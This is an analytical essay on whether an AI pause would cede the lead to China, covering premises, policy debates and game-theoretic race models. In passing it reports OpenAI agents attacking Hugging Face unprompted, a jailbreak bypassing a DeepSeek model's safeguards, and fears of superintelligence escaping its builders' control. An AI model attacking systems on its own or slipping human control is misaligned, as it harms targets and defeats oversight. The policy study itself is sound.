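# The argument that an AI pause would hand the lead to China or another rival state

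## The argument and its premises

The rival-state objection to an AI pause is the claim that, if the United States and its allies stop or slow development of advanced artificial intelligence, China or another rival will overtake them and build superintelligence first. Since 2023, government officials, company heads and analysts have used it to oppose proposals to slow AI. Milder forms, directed at regulation in general, are older.

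A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models, for a set time or until some condition is met. People can keep using existing models. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A pause is unilateral if one country, alone or with its allies, stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a verified mutual pause, all the leading states stop, and each can check that the others comply.

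A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The follower's lag, which equals the leader's lead, is the time since the leader's models first had the ability that the follower's best model has now. If the best Chinese model today matches what American models could first do eight months ago, China's lag and America's lead are both eight months. Compute is the computing power, chiefly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI.

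Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then builds the next. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

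### From Bostrom's book to the open letter

Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the world's future. Later writers on American policy apply the idea to a state instead of a project. They seldom use Bostrom's term, as Mateusz points out in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, but they mean much the same when they write of "robust military superiority" or a decisive economic and military edge.

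Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, lists the worry about China among the usual reasons for leaving AI development alone. As she summarises it, a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States. People elsewhere would then determine, by their competence, whether the world survives and, by their values, what kind of future it gets. The summary contains two fears, one about accidents and one about power, which speakers often treat as one.

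The objection gained a specific target in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, replied the same day. He told Fox News (*Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*) that unless China showed evidence of stopping too, the United States would be restricting only itself and would face a "six months to a year disadvantage". A six-month pause could leave a country six months behind only if it had no lead to begin with, so Rounds may have meant a loss of lead, which is a smaller harm. Another Republican, then-senator JD Vance, was inclined to side with the signatories' caution.

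The best-known version of the argument came in April from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. But he also wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt says pause artificial intelligence research would benefit China*. In May, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quoted John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, making the point more bluntly: "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop".

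The Institute responded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control. The signatories had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", not just American ones. But by the Institute's own account, very few developers could train such models at the time, and the best known of them were American, so the burden would have fallen mostly on the American side. No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that the work was still moving ahead quickly, though amid much more public unease.

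### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A Western pause would not stop rivals.
2. They would overtake the West before the pause ended.
3. Whoever first reaches superintelligence gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than the added danger of going on.

The conclusion that the West should not pause depends on all four premises. If rivals also paused, they would not overtake the West. If they continued but failed to overtake it before it resumed, the pause would only shrink its lead. If being first brought only a temporary advantage, the West could lose the race and recover. And if continuing were more dangerous than a rival's victory, the West should pause even if it knew it would lose.

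The claim that rivals would not stop is a prediction about how they would react to an American pause, and what Beijing and Chinese companies do while America races tests it only indirectly. The best available evidence is Chinese policy, spending and safety practice, together with game-theoretic analysis of what a rival would gain by stopping or continuing. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing commonly just assert that China would race anyway. In early 2025 he thought that the Chinese leadership cared mostly about particular applications of AI, and that an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to win. His view needs checking against what China has done since.

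Whether rivals would overtake in time is much easier to put into numbers. Let L be the leader's lead in months, P the length of the pause in months, and r the rival's speed during the pause as a fraction of the leader's former pace. The rival then covers rP months of ground, and it overtakes if

rP > L.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader is eight months ahead (L = 8). If the rival moves at the leader's old pace (r = 1), a six-month pause leaves the leader two months ahead, and a twelve-month pause leaves it four months behind. But if the rival had been keeping up partly by copying American models, and manages only half that pace once there is nothing new to copy (r = 0.5), the leader is still two months ahead after a twelve-month pause. For pacing, in which the leader slows down rather than stops, r is replaced by the difference between the two sides' speeds. Benchmarks provide estimates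 of L, while chip counts and evidence of copying bear on r.

The premise that the leader would gain a decisive and lasting advantage is the one least supported by measurement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, asserts it outright in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that a country can compensate elsewhere for falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not for falling behind in superintelligence. The usual precedent is the atomic bomb. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a state whose monopoly is about to end must either use the weapon or lose its advantage. The United States let its advantage lapse, so the precedent supports "decisive" better than "lasting". Even "decisive" is disputable, since nobody knows whether a few bombs would have subdued a Soviet Union that had already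 survived the German invasion.

Mateusz takes this doubt further by separating the claim that such a technology is possible from the claim that a state could build it soon enough to matter. He also argues that being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still did not get the political outcomes it wanted. These cases show how hard it is to impose a government without unacceptable losses. They are weaker evidence about what a leading state with a superintelligence and fewer scruples could do.

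Some opponents of a pause don't rely on the strong form of this premise. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, which has a finish line and a permanent winner, from an indefinite one, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which either side can always recover. They consider AI an indefinite race but still oppose a pause. They argue that if China caught up for a while and expected to fall behind again, its leaders might attack Taiwan before they lost the chance. That danger would exist even without superintelligence. But a reversible loss is a weaker reason to accept the risk of an AI catastrophe than permanent subjection would be, and Prasad and Welch make an exception if existential safety concerns become overwhelming.

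That weighing is the business of the last premise. Let d be the amount by which a pause lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and v the amount by which it raises the probability of a rival's victory. Let C and R stand for how bad the catastrophe and the victory would be. The pause is worth its price if

d × C > v × R.

Technical work on AI safety bears on d, and the other premises determine v. C and R are partly moral and political judgments, which no benchmark can settle. Supporters of the objection have a good point about d. If a careless rival builds the same system a little later, a Western pause may remove very little danger and could even add some. Critics answer that C may include everyone's death, including that of the rival's population. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, also questions R. He thinks a ruler who controlled a technological singularity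 would have no revolt to fear and little reason to oppress anyone. This part of the reply is more speculative, because it depends on a guess about how rulers would behave with more wealth than any ruler has ever had.

### Near the self-improvement threshold

The objection is strongest when AI is close to taking over its own development. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, describes this turning point as the "crossover", when most of the inputs to further progress come from the AI itself. The rise from human level to superintelligence might then take anywhere from minutes to centuries.

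A month of lead could be worth more after that point because capability may double more quickly. If capability, however one scores it, doubles every twelve months, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A lead that had been a commercial convenience would then be a very large advantage, and a leader that had spent those six months on a pause would have no such advantage or be far behind. The calculation assumes that the doublings continue. Shortages of chips, or experiments that take a fixed time to run, could stop them early, and Alexander gave the limits of compute as his reason for scepticism in 2023.

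The claim of decisive advantage looks much weaker without some such acceleration. In the discussion that KatjaGrace (2014) opened in *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget holding only a modest share of world output. He agreed that very fast change could give such a team a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that a lead could also be decisive in a slower takeoff, one resembling the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reported an important flaw in one of his key arguments and offered an improved version of it.

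Alexander argues that if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity or the car, coming second matters little, because everyone ends up with it. If it improves itself overnight, coming second matters enormously, but nobody has time to test the system at one level before it reaches the next, and the winner is unlikely to control what it has built. Relying on fast self-improvement to establish premise 3 therefore makes premise 4 harder to defend. For both premises to hold, self-improvement must fall roughly between these cases, quick enough to make a lead decisive but slow enough for a careful developer to stay in control.

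A pause would do the most for safety in the same period when it could lose the most lead. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models the best time to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of people now alive. He finds that a pause helps most when the system exists but has not been fully deployed, because its developers can then study it directly and use it in their safety work. In many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years.

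### Why China

Advocates of the objection nearly always mean China. It is the chief geopolitical rival of the United States and the only rival whose developers release models anywhere near the frontier, though how far they lag is disputed. Premise 2 requires more than hostility, because a state also needs the chips, engineers and money to overtake. Russia also comes up, as when Sherman warned of ceding AI supremacy to "China or Russia" in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). But Russia has no developer of comparable standing, and speakers mention it more as another adversary than as a state that could take the lead. Other states matter mainly if China joins a pause. One of the ways Bostrom lists that a pause could backfire is that the work might move to "less cooperative states", which he doesn't name.

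### Three versions of the objection

People use the same words to oppose three different policies. One version opposes a unilateral pause. The four premises fit this version most directly, but Alexander maintains that almost nobody defends such a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he writes a mock dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. He backs this up with statements from the activist group PauseAI and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a ban, both of whom want a halt that binds the major powers jointly.

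A more moderate version of the argument allows the leader to slow down, but not by more than its present lead. Bostrom calls this "burning lead" and finds it relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement regime and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that it allows little delay in a close race, and that the leading developer is now only a few months ahead. The objection still applies to longer delays. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and no plausible national lead would cover a delay that long unless rivals slowed down too.

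The broadest version of the argument opposes any agreement, on the ground that rivals would sign it and cheat. Premise 1 then means that rivals would say they had stopped but continue in secret, and premise 2 means that their hidden programme would be large and fast enough to overtake. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told Rounds at a Senate hearing that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker, as Defense Daily reported, and he preferred to delay China through export controls on chips. This version depends on how well inspectors could detect large training runs, so evidence that China would not follow an American pause does not support it. Bostrom also worries about covert programmes, but he thinks a limited deal might work between two countries that are nearly level. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps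 with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres stand idle.

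## Who makes the argument, and how large a lead they want

### Aschenbrenner's military case

In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do in battle. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

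Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to open a gap of that size within a few years, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead in AI equals 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the lead the coalition had over Iraq, while a two-month lead equals less than two years. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI went from human level to far above it in that time, but his Gulf War comparison supports only the longer lead.

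Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent too. He suggests that better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable the missile forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. This is all conjecture, and these measures would have to work almost perfectly, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

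His second claim, that a larger lead also improves safety, matters more for the question of a pause. If the United States were only two months ahead, he expects it to rush through the period of rapid self-improvement for fear of China, with no spare time to check what it had built. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the period to get better assurances that the systems are safe. So one of the best-known advocates of winning the race accepts a delay as long as the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, provided it comes later and America is far enough ahead.

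Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be more like one that cut both arsenals to almost nothing, under which a small hidden programme could upset the balance. This argument depends on his belief that a lead of months could be decisive. If a decisive lead would have to be years long, inspectors would have much longer to notice a violation.

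### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the US government tightens export controls on chips and acts against smuggling and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American models then have that lead in 2028, and it is growing. In the second, the government does not close these loopholes. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

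Anthropic argues against the second world partly because of repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to do their surveillance and enforcement, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also cites military power. Its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

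Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic says that a close race would make developers on both sides less careful. It adds that Chinese developers are already less careful, citing a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the Center used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This result is relevant to how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, but it measures how easily people can misuse a model, not how likely its developers are to lose control of it.

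Anthropic describes the competition as an "ongoing contest" with no finish line, whereas Aschenbrenner expects somebody to win for good. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could probably make good enough chips in large numbers, build power stations faster than America and steal the algorithms. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that Chinese labs are short of chips above all, and that they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.

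Anthropic estimates that tighter policy might achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months. It does not base this estimate on the time that safety work needs or on the military advantage that such a lead would bring. It put the lead at the time of writing at "at least several months", which is closer to its bad scenario than to its good one. Anthropic wanted the lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI and a stronger position in talks with China, and it did not propose using any of the lead to slow development.

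Some analysts doubt that export controls can produce such a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening the controls. Other estimates put the gap much higher, and it might have closed even faster without the controls. Still, the claim is a reason to doubt that policy can reliably produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

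### Amodei's case for pacing

Four months after that paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with what its developers want, could take over the entire internet.

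He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic undertook to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now makes such agreements difficult.
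3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes the risk of disaster would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels and developers spent that time on alignment.

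His limit on the second step is a moderate form of the rival-state objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect models from theft, and he expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years.

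Amodei's numbers are hard to reconcile. In a second essay, in November, he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his own rule, that lead is too short to allow an extra year or two. Wider export controls might make up the difference, but over three to five years, and he fears the internet-wide attack within one. A delay of a few months could still be useful, and outside evaluators can start work whatever the size of the lead. But the full year or two he hopes for would require a much larger lead or slower Chinese progress.

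But his rule may be too strict. It assumes that Chinese labs would keep moving at America's former pace (r = 1 in the notation of the previous section). Anthropic's own paper suggests a lower r, since it says Chinese labs keep up by distilling American models and using them for research. If r is lower, democracies could slow by more than their lead without falling behind. They might still lose the lead, because Chinese labs could keep copying what American companies had already released until the two sides were level.

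Amodei does not rule out global agreements, but he says any deal must be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would bring no decisive advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would begin with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and with tests of powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a limit on the overall rate of development would be much harder to agree on, because each side could gain so much by defecting.

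### The November essay and the rejection of a pause

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can make it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not do so. Only the first of these arguments concerns rivals, and it no longer counts against a pause if those states stop too. To argue against a verified mutual pause, Amodei has to rely on the benefits of AI, his confidence in safety work and the difficulty of verification.

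The second essay proposes an American law to pace AI development. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit is the most specific of these. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI building AI from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

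A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of a lead of six to 12 months. The lead could shrink by more than that, because each new frontier model would bring another wait, or by less, because human researchers and older models would keep working in the meantime. Estimating the loss requires modeling how much AI contributes to AI research.

Amodei deals with China briefly in the November essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his reply as saying that America has other ways to slow China down, must weigh the worry about China against the need for safety, and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This last point is the closest Amodei comes to saying that the present lead is already enough for something. He also backs three bills on chip controls. Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers Anthropic's safety standards far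 too low, agrees with all of these positions.

### Officials and rival companies

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the September essay appeared. Asked in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

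Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was less absolute. He wanted "some guardrails", though none that would lose America its edge over China. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, joined Trump in defending minimal regulation. Even so, the administration later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

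Amodei and the administration disagree less about China than this exchange suggests. He approvingly cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He and Trump differ mainly over how dangerous it is to continue at full speed. Amodei thinks the danger justifies giving up part of the lead, while Trump has said, without explaining how, that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Winning might keep dangerous systems out of Chinese hands, but it would not make American systems easier to control.

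Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had taken the hardest line a month before Amodei's essay. According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), he warned that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI took Amodei's side in September and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and concludes that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. His estimate does not cover a pause, so it is a better reply to Zuckerberg's complaint about regulation than to the fear of a long halt.

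All these company heads have money at stake. Dave Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) observes that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed rules for everyone. Export controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that rules only companies with many lawyers can satisfy would let the incumbents keep new competitors out.

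A slowdown would also delay Anthropic's products, so the company has reasons to oppose one as well as to favor it. But investors do not seem to have minded. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that pacing on these terms is not very costly for the company proposing it. Meta has the opposite interest because it would have to obey rules it did not design.

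An NBC News poll cited in Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) found that 70% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. This doesn't show that they support a pause, because respondents did not have to choose between caution and keeping the lead. Someone can fear AI and still think that China would build it less safely.

### How large a lead would be enough

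Suppose that the leader wants at least m months of lead left when a pause ends. Then it can afford a pause of P months only if

L − rP ≥ m.

In Aschenbrenner's example, a six-month delay cuts a two-year lead to 18 months, if China advances as fast as America did. Amodei objects only to slowing so much that China pulls ahead, so his rule, taken literally, requires no minimum lead. The May paper from his company, Anthropic, requires a larger lead, since it counts a lead of a few months as the bad outcome. By that standard, a lead of six to 12 months leaves little or no room for delay. Zuckerberg would not risk even one month, so he wants to keep roughly whatever lead America has.

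Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put America further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer. In her article for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, she argues that the answer implied by American policy is "the larger, the better", and that the required lead keeps changing because it depends on how threatening China seems. Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people continued to say that China was catching up or might be winning.

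Qian traces this impression to six beliefs about Chinese strengths. Three concern the inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. She disputes the belief that returning researchers will strengthen China's labs, citing a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which is partly why Aschenbrenner expected China to build faster. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

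Labs in both countries draw the data for their first round of training from much the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. The later rounds need specialised material, which Chinese labs still buy. These rounds have become far more important. Qian cites an estimate that their share of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic will have risen from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

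The other three beliefs are that China is ahead in making money from AI, in the use of its open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and in spreading AI through its economy. By this reasoning, if America slowed down, it would give up the one area where it leads and China would keep the rest. Qian considers many such claims ill-informed, because people mistake government plans for achievements and treat a few examples as typical.

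Some of China's strengths here are real. Kumari cites figures from *Fortune* that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face last year, and that some of them can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. But a pause in building more capable models would not stop American companies from selling the ones they have, cutting prices or helping customers to use them. China's strengths would matter more if the best models stopped improving, and they are a reason to compete harder on adoption during a pause, but they do not show that China would reach superintelligence first.

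Qian's replies on inputs are most convincing for short delays. Talent, electricity and data change slowly, and she argues that a loss of researchers, for example, could not alter frontier progress within the time that pacing would take. Over ten years, though, China might train more engineers and learn to make the chips that its power stations could run. The vagueness she found is partly defensible, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so nobody can say exactly how large a lead that work will need. But this uncertainty is a reason to give a range, or a rule for when to start using the lead, since a lead that is always judged too small to use does nothing for safety.

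Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, thinks it is too early to ask how large a lead is needed, because people have not said what the lead is in. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he says one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and government offices. To him, a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if its systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. One would still have to ask whether this capability worked outside a test, whether China could use it on a large scale and whether the advantage would outlast the next model release.

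Bauschard says that somebody still has to build the drones and find the minerals, energy and trained people for them. This weakens arguments that infer military domination directly from a benchmark score. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence will design and run the factories too. That may eventually be true, but a lead in models would then be valuable only if it lasted until the factories were built.

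Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while treating the same systems as obedient weapons in China's hands. The charge is only partly fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities for China. He writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. He is more confident that an American lead would leave Americans in control, and that confidence depends on the safety work he wants more time for.

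A large lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it offer China a deal that includes a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China's leaders would have to trust that promise while losing any means of enforcing it.

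## Game theory: when racing beats pausing

A rival's decision to pause or keep racing in response to a pause depends on what it expects to gain from each. A game-theoretic model lists the players, their options and how much each player values every combination of choices. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Two payoff tables

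*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will" as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players prefer both cooperating to both defecting, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In each cell below, the first number is America's score and the second is China's.

| | China pauses | China races |
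|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, America gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

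Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, better known as a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, and each is tempted to leave for a hare if he thinks the others will. The next table uses their four scores, arranged to match their description of the game. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races.)

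| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America still races if it expects China to race, but it now prefers to pause if China pauses. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that only the order of such scores is meaningful. Which of the two games applies depends on whether a state would rather race alone than have both sides pause. It would if it believed that it could control superintelligence and that dominating its rival was worth a great deal, but not if it thought that even a race it was sure to win would probably end badly.

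Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race should hold the second belief. A superintelligence that can overpower a nuclear-armed rival can also overpower the state that built it if its builders lose control. A rival that expected such a system would have reason to attack before it was finished. And the few people in charge of it could override courts and elections at home. These dangers make racing alone less attractive, and they all follow from the assumption that motivates the race, which is that superintelligence would give decisive military power.

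Their conclusion also assumes that states seek to survive rather than to dominate. Such a state gains little from winning the race that a reliable mutual pause would not also give it. If American or Chinese leaders want dominance for its own sake, or expect enormous wealth from superintelligence, they may accept a modest risk of disaster, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. By contrast, somebody who is nearly certain that any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone would draw up a third payoff table, in which pausing is best even if the rival races.

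### Racing to the precipice

A developer can race with more or less care, a choice the tables leave out. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

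A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

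se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if that number is above 1. Safety falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises as skill becomes more important.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team leads the second by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when

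s = Δ/e,

so the leader can take that much care before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. At full enmity, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety and no more. This is Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But if e = 0.5, the leader can spend twice its lead, because the second team would rather lose to a careful rival than win dangerously. His rule therefore assumes something about China, namely that its leaders consider an American victory about as bad as a catastrophe.

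The risk of disaster varies widely with the assumptions. Setting μ at 1.5, for example, the formulas give these probabilities:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information.

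The model supports the fear that a careful developer can lose to a careless one. But no team in it can decline to build, and somebody always builds the AI. The model therefore shows how hostility leads teams to take fewer precautions, but it cannot show how a rival would respond to a pause.

### Information and catching up

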